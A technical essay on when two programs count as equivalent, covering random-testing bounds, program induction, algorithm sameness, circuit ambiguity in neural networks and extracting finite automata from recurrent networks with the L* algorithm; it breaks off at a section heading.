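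An explanation can't be defended that way, because it has to match the target, including its quirks. A fix has to meet a requirement, which the developers' code may itself meet in a quirky way. If the declared domain includes Greek text, an explanation that gets ΣΣ wrong is false, even if a user would prefer its count.

### What agreement on random tests establishes

If a search finds no counterexample, we can still infer something about how often two programs differ, provided we know how the test inputs were chosen. We start with a distribution over the declared domain, which gives each input some probability of being drawn. The disagreement rate d is the probability that the programs give different outputs on an input drawn from this distribution. The programs are approximately equivalent if d is below some small number e.

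Suppose instead that d is at least e, and draw N test inputs independently.

1. On any one test, the programs agree with probability 1 − d, which is at most 1 − e.
2. Because the tests are independent, we can multiply these probabilities, so the programs agree on all N tests with probability at most (1 − e)ᴺ.
3. To bring this down to 5%, we need N to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e). For e = 0.001, that is 2,995 tests.

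If two programs agree on about 3,000 inputs drawn at random from some distribution, we can say with 95% confidence that they differ on less than 0.1% of inputs from that distribution. For the same confidence that they differ on less than a small fraction e of inputs, we need roughly 3/e tests. The number of tests doesn't depend on how long the programs are or how many possible inputs there are, so this kind of equivalence is testable even on an infinite domain. The programs must halt on the test inputs, or the tester must set a time limit and count exceeding it as an output.

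The 95% refers to the procedure. If the programs differed on at least 0.1% of inputs, 2,995 tests would find no difference at most 5% of the time. We also have to choose the programs before drawing the tests. Otherwise, somebody could write a program that looks up the right answers to those tests and is wrong everywhere else.

### Differences that random tests miss

Suppose two programs each read a 32-bit number and differ on exactly one of the 2³² possible inputs. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding the difference. Finding it with 95% probability would take nearly 13 billion random tests, about three times as many as trying every input once, because random tests often repeat inputs.

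The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. The difference hardly matters if users also enter numbers uniformly at random, but if the one bad input is 0, users may enter it every day.

In one of Etemadi and colleagues' pairs, the two Python programs differ only in how they divide n by k and round down. One uses `int(n / k)` and the other uses `int(n // k)`, and both then check whether the result is odd. The expression `n // k` is exact, but `n / k` gives a floating-point number, which stores only about 16 digits. For positive whole numbers, the two agree whenever n is at most 2⁵³, or 9,007,199,254,740,992. If n is one more than that and k is 1, the exact result is odd, but the floating-point result rounds to an even number. Tests that drew n from 1 to a million would never reveal the difference, however many were run. None of the eight versions of Mokav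 that Etemadi and colleagues tried found it either.

An adversary can make a program fail only on inputs that tests are unlikely to include. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) found 21 wrong answers from programming competitions with deliberately inserted code that fails only when a particular, unlikely constant appears in the input. They suspect that the programmers wanted the extra points that competitors get for breaking other people's code. Random tests would almost never include the constant, but anyone who reads the code can see it.

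The adversary may also choose the inputs. Some programs compare long texts by computing a short number, called a hash, from each one. If there are a billion possible hashes, two different random texts have the same hash about once in a billion comparisons, and the program then wrongly treats them as identical. Shi and colleagues' system searches for such a pair by computing hashes for a large pool of texts and looking for any two texts with the same hash. A pool of tens of thousands of texts is usually enough, because it contains around a billion pairs.

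Directed search isn't always easy, though. Sinha and colleagues started with 403 incorrect programs and removed the 58 that random inputs could break within a minute, as well as those with planted constants. In early 2025, the best models they tested found counterexamples for fewer than 10% of the remaining 324.

### Using approximate equivalence to choose questions

In program induction, unlike in the examples so far, the target program is hidden, and the task is to write an equivalent one after seeing its outputs on a few inputs. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions for this task. A model may request outputs for inputs of its choice, up to a total of 30 examples. It may also make up to two submissions to a tool that searches for a counterexample and returns one if it finds it. Researchers also use this arrangement for learning finite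 automata.

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses approximate equivalence to decide which outputs to request. A language model first generates a fixed sample of 64 inputs that resemble the given examples. It also writes 64 candidate programs. Candidates that give the same outputs on the whole sample form a class, which is weighted by the probabilities the model assigns to its programs.

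For example, suppose the hidden function gives 4 on input 2, and the candidates are 2n, n² and n + 2, with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. On input 0 they give 0, 0 and 2, which separates only n + 2 from the others. On input 3 they give 6, 9 and 5, so any of these answers would leave a single candidate. The algorithm requests the most uncertain output, measured in bits. The uncertainty is about 1.56 bits for input 3 and 0.81 for input 0, so it requests the output for input 3. It then discards the candidates whose output differs from the answer, and stops when one class has more than half of the remaining weight.

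This can save a lot of questions. If the correct class starts with a thousandth of the weight and every answer rules out at least half of what remains, nine questions are enough to bring its share above one half. Random testing would take about 3,000 answers from the target to check a single program to within 0.1%. Chan and Cotterell's method also needs a large sample for that precision, but it runs most of the sample only on the candidates.

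The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. The simple bound assumes one program chosen in advance, whereas here the algorithm selects from many, and the more programs it considers, the likelier it is that a wrong one matches the target on the sample by luck. Chan and Cotterell therefore prove a bound that depends on p, the probability that the language model gave the program at the start. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program that matches the target on all N sampled inputs has a disagreement rate of at most

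(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / N.

With N = 64, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.001, the bound is about 15%, which is not very reassuring. It also assumes that the program matches the target on the whole sample, but the algorithm usually stops after checking the target's outputs on only two or three inputs. The algorithm can therefore return a wrong class that fits those outputs if that class started with more weight than the right one.

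Chan and Cotterell compared their algorithm with Wei and colleagues' approach, in which the language model chooses its own questions and when to stop. Both methods started from one example.

| Model | Correct, model alone | Correct, new algorithm | Examples seen, model alone | Examples seen, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 13.4% | 16.6% | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 12.9% | 21.2% | 16.6 | 12.9 |
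| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8% | 22.9% | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0% | 33.4% | 11.1 | 10.8 |
| Olmo3-7B | 6.4% | 24.0% | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.9% | 17.0% | 16.2 | 13.5 |

The algorithm helped every model except Ministral-8B. With ten starting examples, the largest gain was 22 percentage points, for Olmo3-7B, and the best accuracy was 41.5%, for Qwen2.5-32B. Choosing the questions well contributed little to accuracy, since random questions from the same sample gave accuracies within a few points, though they required about one more example on average.

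The main problem was the candidate programs. Depending on the model, between 13% and 49% of runs ended because no candidate matched the target's outputs, and another 34% to 63% returned a wrong program. The language models tended to give too much weight to the class they ranked highest, so the algorithm often stopped too early. In a separate experiment with samples of 2 to 256 inputs, larger samples made the algorithm less likely to settle on the target's class, but when it did, the program it returned was more often correct.

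"Correct" in these results means Mokav found no counterexample. Mokav searches for inputs on which the two programs give different outputs, rather than drawing inputs from the distribution behind the sample, so it can find a counterexample to a program that satisfies the bound. Chan and Cotterell acknowledge this and suggest describing the intended inputs more closely when generating the sample.

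## Sorting programs and small XOR networks: one function, several algorithms

Two equivalent programs can work in completely different ways. Here are three programs that sort a list of eight digits into ascending order:

- Insertion sort takes the items in turn and moves each one left past every larger item.
- Merge sort combines single items into sorted pairs, pairs into fours, and the fours into the whole list. To combine two sorted parts, it keeps comparing their first remaining items and taking the smaller.
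- A lookup table stores the sorted version of each of the 100 million possible lists and never compares two items.

| | Insertion sort | Merge sort | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| Comparisons for that list | 28 | 12 | 0 |
| Comparisons for 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| Output for 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 if the twelfth comparison goes wrong | 1 2 4 5 6 7 3 8 | 1 2 3 5 4 6 7 8 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |

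On the reversed list, insertion sort compares each new item with all the earlier ones, which takes 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 comparisons. Merge sort makes four comparisons in each of its three rounds, or 12 in total. If the list is already sorted, insertion sort needs only one comparison for each new item and is faster than merge sort.

Someone who explains insertion sort as merge sort can predict every output correctly, but will be wrong about how long the program takes and what happens when a part fails. An equivalent program also doesn't show why the programmer chose the original program's steps. For 1,024 items in reverse order, insertion sort makes 523,776 comparisons and merge sort makes 5,120, which is a good reason to use merge sort on long lists. Since both programs compute the same function, that reason depends on their steps.

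### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists face this problem when they write programs that imitate human thought. They call a program weakly equivalent to the mind if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also produces them by the same procedure. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a message in an archived email discussion, explains that strong equivalence requires the programs to match exactly, but not the hardware.

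Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, argues that predicting behaviour is not enough to explain it, and gives the example of a mysterious box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse normally comes before a single one, but the order reverses after a certain longer pattern. A computer model could easily reproduce this and reveal nothing about how the box works. The box is sending English words in Morse code, where a single pulse is "e", a double pulse is "i" and the longer pattern is "c". The regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent French words instead, the regularity would disappear without any change to the wiring.

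The model was tested on too narrow a domain, and a wider one would refute it. But even a model that matched the box on every text could use different steps. An equivalent program would not answer three questions that Pylyshyn lists about a pocket calculator, each of which needs a different kind of answer. The calculator's algorithm explains why logarithms of large numbers take longer than those of small ones, the space it has for storing a number explains why the last digit is sometimes wrong, and its electronics explain faint printing.

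A program's running times can be evidence of which algorithm it uses. Insertion sort is much slower on a reversed list than on a sorted one, while merge sort makes the same number of comparisons on both. But somebody could add delays to merge sort that copy the timings of insertion sort, so timing alone can't show which algorithm a program uses. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* concludes that research into the procedures of human thought must go together with research into the brain processes that carry them out.

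According to *Re: Pylyshyn on Cognitive Architecture*, another message in the archive, strong equivalence would mean that a chess program models a human player only if it runs exactly the same algorithm as the player. One participant objects that this standard would rule out most AI programs as models of thought before anyone had run them. Another replies that such programs could still be a first approximation.

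### Why "the same algorithm" has no single meaning

Strong equivalence also assumes that we can tell when two programs use the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore had asked for a precise relation to decide this. It would have to be stricter than equivalence, to distinguish insertion sort from merge sort, but still ignore details such as the programming language. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no such relation exists.

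Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor has two versions. One repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. Starting from 100 and 30, it makes five subtractions and ends with 10 and 10. The other replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller. It goes from 100 and 30 to 30 and 10 in one step, then stops because 10 divides 30. Someone who can subtract but not divide can use only the subtraction version. Yet mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm" and usually mean the division version, although Euclid described subtraction.

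Writing both versions in a simple low-level language doesn't settle the question, because whether they differ can depend on how numbers are written. If a Turing machine represents numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, and the two versions may become the same program.

The answer can also depend on what the algorithm is for. Suppose program Q computes g, program P computes f, and we want f(g(x)). We could run Q once, store its whole output and give it to P, or store almost nothing and run Q again every time P needs another character. If P and Q are fast and use little memory, the first method is also fast but may need a lot of memory, while the second saves memory but may take time proportional to the square of the input's length. A programmer with plenty of time might call this difference an implementation detail, but one with a strict limit on time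 or memory may be able to use only one of the methods.

Even if we fix one person and one purpose, judgments about which algorithms are the same can contradict each other. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion, and merging the stacks in pairs. This is insertion sort if there is only one stack, and merge sort if every stack contains one paper. For eight papers in reverse order, stacks of 8, 4, 2 and 1 need 28, 16, 12 and 12 comparisons. With many papers, we can change the stack size so gradually that each version seems to be the same algorithm as the next, though the first and last seem different. These judgments conflict because sameness has to be transitive (if X is the same as Y, and Y is the same as Z, then X is the same as Z).

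I think this argument succeeds against a single relation that captures everybody's intuitions, but it leaves room for precise relations with a stated purpose.

Under one such relation, two sorting programs are the same if they make the same number of comparisons on every list. This relation is transitive, and for eight papers it groups stacks of 2 with stacks of 1 and separates them from the others. Someone who cares about memory would need a different relation.

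### A distance between programs

Blass and colleagues also remark that programs have no natural metric, or measure of distance. Doubrovinski (2026) proposes one in *A metric on programs computing the same function*. The metric uses rewriters, which are total programs that take the text of any program and return the text of an equivalent one. A rewriter's complexity is the length of its shortest description (its Kolmogorov complexity). The distance between two equivalent programs is the smallest number k for which some chain of rewriters, each of complexity at most k, turns one program into the other.

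The distance between two programs depends only on the most complex step in rewriting one as the other, so adding a thousand characters to a comment one at a time needs no more complex a rewriter than adding one. This does not prove that every distance is small. Suppose a program contains two pieces of code and a switch that determines which one runs. We could write the new program into the inactive piece, one character at a time, and then try to flip the switch. But a rewriter has to preserve the function of every program it might receive, including programs whose two pieces differ. It can therefore flip the switch only when it has some guarantee that the pieces are equivalent, and no algorithm can decide equivalence in general.

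Doubrovinski proves that the distances have no upper limit for any function. If they had one, a finite number of rewriters would be enough to reach every program for the function from any one of them. A computer could then list all these programs by trying every chain of rewriters, so equivalence to a fixed program would be semi-decidable, which is false for partial programs.

The metric does little to answer Blass and colleagues' objections. A single rewriter could contain the texts of insertion sort and merge sort, swap one for the other, and leave every other program unchanged. The distance between them is therefore at most about the combined complexity of the two texts, which is small. The same is true of any two short programs, however differently they work. The definition also fixes distances only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. Doubrovinski's proofs use facts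 about which programs halt to construct pairs that are far apart. The distance seems to reflect how much information we need to be sure that a rewrite is safe, rather than how much the programs' steps differ.

The definition addresses the problem of long chains, but awkwardly, because only the most complex step counts. Insertion sort and merge sort are therefore no further apart than the most distant neighbours on the chain between them. The definition also doesn't allow for different purposes, since a rewriter can make a program much slower without increasing the distance. For functions defined on infinitely many inputs, even an oracle for the halting problem would not let us estimate the distance to within a constant factor. Doubrovinski leaves open whether this is the only metric with the desired properties.

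### Changing a network's internal values

We can test claims about a neural network's steps by changing values inside it. The following network, built by hand for illustration, computes the XOR of its inputs A and B. Its first layer contains the neurons `or`, `nand` and `a`, which copies A. In the second layer, `x` is 1 if `or`, `nand` and `a` are all 1, and `y` is 1 if `or` and `nand` are 1 and `a` is 0. The output is 1 if `x` or `y` is 1.

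| A, B | `or` | `nand` | `a` | `x` | `y` | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three candidate explanations are all equivalent to the network:

- Conditional: if A is 1, output NOT B; otherwise output B.
- OR–NAND: compute A OR B and A NAND B, and output 1 if both are 1.
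- One-sided: compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", and output 1 if either is 1.

An interchange intervention copies an internal value from one run into another. For example, `nand` is 1 when the input is 0, 1. If we copy this value into a run on 1, 1, the OR–NAND explanation predicts an output of 1, because A OR B is also 1. The network does output 1, because `x` switches on. The prediction is correct for all 16 choices of inputs for the two runs, whether we replace `or` or `nand`.

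The conditional explanation fails this test, although comparing outputs alone could not have ruled it out. Under this explanation, the network computes NOT B at some point, so some neuron or group of neurons should represent that value. For each of the 31 possible groups of hidden neurons, however, some interchange produces a different output from the one the explanation predicts.

But the one-sided explanation also passes every interchange, with `x` and `y` as its two values. Both this and the OR–NAND explanation pass because each describes only some of the neurons, and the test doesn't check the rest. The network computes OR and NAND first and then uses them to compute the one-sided values. Location can also be ambiguous. If a neuron affects the output only through a later neuron that copies it, replacing either one has the same effect on the output.

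### Counting the explanations of trained networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways.

The circuit-first search tested each part of the network with everything else removed and kept the parts that still computed XOR. For each of these circuits, it then listed every way to interpret the neurons as logic gates consistent with their values. It found 85 working circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

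The algorithm-first search started with a formula for XOR and tried to match its intermediate values to groups of neurons. It kept a match only if it scored perfectly on interchange interventions. With only two formulas, the search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

The 159 matches are stronger evidence of ambiguity than the 45,543 readings, because the readings only had to fit the values that neurons take in ordinary runs. A list of 24 readings for one circuit in another XOR network shows how easily a circuit can have many readings. In some of them, two neurons in the first layer compute NAND and NOR. NAND is never 0 while NOR is 1, so ordinary runs can't show what the next neuron would do with that combination. "Copy NAND" and "NAND or NOR" therefore both fit that neuron, and Méloux and colleagues count them as separate readings.

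Some of the other readings conflict. In one, the output negates one neuron in the second layer and ignores its neighbour, and in another it copies the neighbour. Changing these neurons one at a time could help show which is right. Others differ only by a redundant gate, and many people would call them the same algorithm. If Blass and colleagues are right, there is no neutral way to count the different algorithms on the list.

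Interventions do narrow the choice. For that second network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth, and only four matched perfectly. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though not significantly beyond four gates.

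They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. The whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain even one working circuit to join them to, but those layers might contain none.

### Ambiguity in language models

Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a language model, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with two-step questions, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. When Yavuz replaced the values of 12 chosen neurons with those from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", the model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered "Simba".

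Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons. On the Lion King riddle, four neurons were enough to make Qwen3-1.7B prefer "Simba", while two other models needed seven and eight. Across the three models, the full group of 12 changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the answer. Yavuz identified these pairs from the models' scores for the two answers and did not check what text the models would generate.

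The result can also depend on the kind of intervention. In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the values barely changed from question to question. The model relied on a nearly constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about the particular question. The drop from zeroing the neurons therefore does not show that they store facts about capitals.

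*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a circuit causally necessary if removing it makes the behaviour worse, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when the rest of the network receives values from a different run. Strict versions of these conditions are hard to meet because networks often have redundant pathways. If either of two pathways can produce the behaviour alone, removing one may change nothing.

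Different circuits can perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but they worked on each other's words, and interchange interventions showed that their internal values could be swapped. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits gave at least 99% of the performance.

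In contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying seven reasonable choices in the analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. The two results are compatible because Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the method fixed. Together they suggest that anyone who finds two circuits should test whether one can replace the other before deciding that the ambiguity is harmless.

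### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks work in the same way, without first finding out what that way is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all of these networks, so Sun and Toneva use a test based on samples:

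1. Make a variant of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task.
2. Check whether a network's internal values are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of values are close if a linear transformation can turn one into the other with little error.
3. Repeat this many times and compute a score called congruity. The score is 1 if a network's own variant is closer exactly half the time, so that the test can't tell the two networks apart. It is 0 if the network's own variant is always closer.

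Sun and Toneva measured congruity between networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for the task. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 networks for each procedure, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same procedure had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the group of sorting procedures, and only 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

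The networks gave nearly the same outputs, so comparing outputs alone would hardly have distinguished them. The intermediate score for different sorting procedures also fits Blass and colleagues' view that algorithms can be more or less alike. Sun and Toneva likewise make their definition depend on a chosen level of detail, because they found that a definition without one fails.

Sun and Toneva then compared language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families. If a small model and a large one share an algorithm, researchers could study the small one instead. The method doesn't require them to interpret a circuit, but they still have to find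 it, because making the variants requires knowing which parts of each model matter. Sun and Toneva took this information from the earlier studies.

### Does an explanation have to describe the actual mechanism?

Researchers disagree about how much of this matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes two views. Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that an explanation should recover it. Pragmatists judge explanations by how useful they are for concrete tasks.

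For a pragmatist, several good explanations may be no worse than one. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is convenient. Somebody who only wants to predict a network's outputs can likewise choose the clearest of several equivalent programs.

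A realist needs evidence that singles out one explanation. Simplicity is one basis for choosing, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria of this kind, but Méloux and colleagues found that it did not leave a single explanation in their experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of two equally small explanations that mirror each other, so no criterion that treats them alike can choose between them. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test that would require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states, or to show that the ones it omits have no effect.

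For the hand-built XOR network, this test would reject both the OR–NAND and the one-sided explanation as incomplete, and accept an account in which the network computes OR and NAND and then the one-sided values. A pragmatist may also need this fuller account. Suppose the neuron `x` fails and always gives 0. The network then outputs 0 on the input (1, 0) and is still right on the other three inputs. The one-sided explanation predicts this, but the OR–NAND explanation can't, because nothing in it corresponds to `x`.

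## Finite automata extracted from recurrent networks

For some restricted kinds of program, a computer can decide equivalence over infinitely many inputs. One such kind is the deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads a string of symbols from left to right and then accepts or rejects it. An automaton consists of

- a finite alphabet of symbols;
- a finite set of states, one of which is the start state;
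- a rule that gives the next state for every combination of a state and a symbol;
- a choice of which states are accepting.

The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol. For example, an automaton with three states can recognise the strings of a's and b's in which the number of a's is divisible by three. The states stand for the remainders 0, 1 and 2. The automaton starts at remainder 0, which is the only accepting state. Each a moves it to the next remainder, with 0 following 2, and each b leaves it where it is. A set of strings is a regular language if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings.

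A small automaton is a good explanation because a reader can draw it on paper and trace a string through it. Researchers have therefore tried to extract automata from recurrent neural networks, which also read their input one symbol at a time. In *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, Marzouk (2020) describes the ultimate goal as a compiler that turns the program in a network's weights into a symbolic program that is easier to analyse and debug.

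### Running two automata in parallel

To compare two automata, we run both on the same string and track the pair of states they are in. If they have m and n states, there are only m × n possible pairs. A computer can start from the pair of start states, try every symbol from every pair it reaches, and stop when no new pairs appear. If it reaches a pair in which only one state is accepting, the string that led there is a counterexample. If it never does, the automata are equivalent.

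If the automata differ, they differ on some string of length at most m + n − 2. We can prove this by sorting their states into groups.

1. Put all m + n states together and divide them into accepting and rejecting states. If one of these groups is empty, the automata are equivalent. Otherwise there are two groups.
2. Split the groups in rounds. Two states stay together only if every symbol takes them to states that were in the same group as each other. After k rounds, two states in the same group give the same verdict on every string of up to k symbols.
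3. Every round that changes anything adds at least one group. There are two groups at the start and never more than m + n, so at most m + n − 2 rounds change anything.
4. Once a round changes nothing, later rounds can't either, so states that are still together agree on every string. If the automata differ, their start states must therefore separate by round m + n − 2, and a string of at most that length tells them apart.

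If two automata have three states each and an alphabet of two symbols, agreement on the 31 strings of up to four symbols proves that they agree on every string. For programs in general, there is no such limit on the inputs that need checking.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, constructs an automaton for an unknown regular language by sending two kinds of query to a "teacher", which can be a person or a program. The teacher answers a membership query by saying whether a particular string is in the language. In an equivalence query, the teacher is given a proposed automaton, called the hypothesis, and must either confirm that it is correct or supply a counterexample.

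L* records the answers to membership queries in a table. Each row is labeled with a string and each column with an ending, and the entry is 1 if the string followed by the ending is in the language. Two strings with different rows must lead to different states in any correct automaton, because there is an ending that produces a string in the language when added to one of them but not when added to the other.

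Suppose the unknown language contains the strings in which the number of a's is divisible by three. L* starts with the empty string as its only row and its only ending. The entry is 1 because zero is divisible by three. L* then tries each one-symbol string. The string a has the entry 0, which matches no existing row, so L* adds a row for it and tries the strings that extend it by one symbol.

| String | Entry with nothing added |
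|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 |
| a | 0 |
| b | 1 |
| aa | 0 |
| ab | 0 |

There are two different rows, so the first hypothesis has two states. Reading an a moves it from the start state to the other state, where it stays, because aa and ab have the same row as a. This automaton accepts exactly the strings with no a's. The teacher answers the equivalence query with the counterexample aaa, which is in the language although the hypothesis rejects it. The correct automaton has three states, so the bound guarantees a counterexample of at most 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 symbols, and here none is shorter.

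L* now adds rows for aaa and its prefixes. The strings a and aa both have the entry 0, so they count as the same state. But adding one more a to each gives aa and aaa, which have the entries 0 and 1. To distinguish them, L* adds a as a second ending.

| String | Nothing added | a added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 0 | 1 |
| aaa | 1 | 0 |

The table now has three different rows. The row for aaa matches the one for the empty string, so a third a leads back to the start state. The new hypothesis is the correct automaton, and the teacher accepts it. The whole run takes 14 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

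Each counterexample adds at least one state to L*'s hypothesis, which never has more states than the smallest correct automaton. If that automaton has n states, L* needs at most n − 1 counterexamples.

### What L* needs from its teacher

In *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) present what they believe is the first computer-checked proof that L\* is correct. They wrote the algorithm in Lean, so their proofs apply directly to the code that runs. They also separate two assumptions about the teacher that people usually make together.

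If the teacher's membership answers describe a regular language and all its counterexamples are genuine, L* always finishes and returns an automaton no larger than the smallest correct one. To prove that this automaton is also correct, Mascherbauer and Aichernig need the teacher to be complete, meaning that it accepts a hypothesis only if no counterexample exists. Suppose a teacher for the language above tested only strings of up to two symbols. Its counterexamples would all be genuine, but it would accept the incorrect two-state hypothesis, which L* would then return.

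The teacher in their demonstration tests 500 random strings, so it isn't complete. The parallel search would provide a complete teacher if the target were itself a known automaton, but nobody has one for most other targets. Fica and Otop (2025) note in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* that people who use this kind of learning on smartcards and network protocols can answer membership queries by running the system, but can only approximate answers to equivalence queries.

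### Using a recurrent network as the teacher

A recurrent network stores a list of numbers called its state vector. Each time it reads a symbol, it computes a new vector from the symbol and the old vector. If the network classifies strings, a final component accepts or rejects the string based on the last vector. Such a network resembles a finite automaton whose states are vectors, except that it may have infinitely many states.

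Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) used trained recurrent networks as teachers for L* in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. In the extended version of the paper (2022), they tested the method on more networks.

To answer a membership query, the method runs the network on the string. To answer an equivalence query, it divides the network's possible state vectors into regions and treats each region as one state of a finite automaton, called the abstraction. It determines each region's transitions by trying a single vector from that region. It then runs the abstraction and the hypothesis in parallel to look for conflicts.

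For example, suppose L* has proposed the three-state automaton above, and the network's vectors after a and aa fall in the same region. The hypothesis puts a and aa in different states, and adding one more a distinguishes them, since the hypothesis rejects aa and accepts aaa. The abstraction treats a and aa as the same state, so it must classify aa and aaa the same way. Either the hypothesis or the abstraction must be wrong about the network, so the method runs the network on aa and aaa. If the network also rejects aa and accepts aaa, the region is too coarse, and the method splits it. Otherwise, the hypothesis is wrong about at least one of the two strings, and L* receives that string as a counterexample.

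Every counterexample is genuine, because running the network confirms it. But the teacher isn't complete, because, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge, the hypothesis and the abstraction can agree with each other while both differ from the network.

This is a problem early on, when both automata are tiny. To avoid stopping too soon, Weiss and colleagues made the first split much finer than later ones, dividing the vectors along up to ten dimensions at once. They also tested some extra strings before accepting a hypothesis. Without these precautions, the method accepted most of L*'s first hypotheses, and the resulting automata typically agreed with the networks on only 54% to 75% of test strings.

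### How well extraction worked

The traditional benchmark is the Tomita grammars, a set of seven simple languages. One contains every string of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row. None needs an automaton with more than five states. In the 2018 experiments, the method extracted the correct automaton from each of seven networks in under two seconds. The extended version used smaller networks, and extraction took under one second. These languages are too easy to test the method well, since L* also succeeded on all seven when Weiss and colleagues answered the equivalence queries with random strings alone.

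For a harder test, they generated 30 random automata with five or ten states and alphabets of three or five symbols. They trained six networks on each, using two common designs, the LSTM and the GRU, and three hidden sizes (roughly, how many numbers each layer carries from one symbol to the next). Each extraction had a 30-second limit. Each row of the table gives averages for ten networks trained on ten-state languages.

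| Network and hidden size | Network's test accuracy | States extracted | Time | Agreement with network, strings of 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 | 91% | 67.8 | 31 s | 88% |
| LSTM, 100 | 99% | 23.4 | 21 s | 99% |
| LSTM, 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 16 s | 100% |
| GRU, 50 | 94% | 76.2 | 29 s | 92% |
| GRU, 100 | 100% | 23.3 | 14 s | 100% |
| GRU, 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 12 s | 100% |

The largest networks produced the smallest automata. Ten states are enough for the language the networks were trained on, and L* adds a state only when the network's classifications of actual strings require it, so any extra states come from the network's errors. Some of the GRUs of size 100 produced automata with more than ten states, so they must depart from that language even though their test accuracy rounds to 100%.

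The agreement figures come from samples of 1,000 random strings of each length. By the earlier sampling bound, a perfect score on such a sample supports only the claim that the automaton and the network differ on less than about 0.3% of strings of that length.

Older methods did worse on the same networks. Christian Omlin and Lee Giles's 1996 method divides every dimension of the state vector into equal intervals before extraction begins. Even with two intervals per dimension, a vector of 50 numbers gives 2⁵⁰ regions. After 500 seconds, some of the automata had about 100,000 states and still lacked the transitions needed to process most long strings. Another method, which groups similar vectors into at most 31 clusters, worked about as well as the new method on GRUs trained on the simpler languages, but its agreement with the LSTMs ranged from 65% to 98%.

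### Nested parentheses

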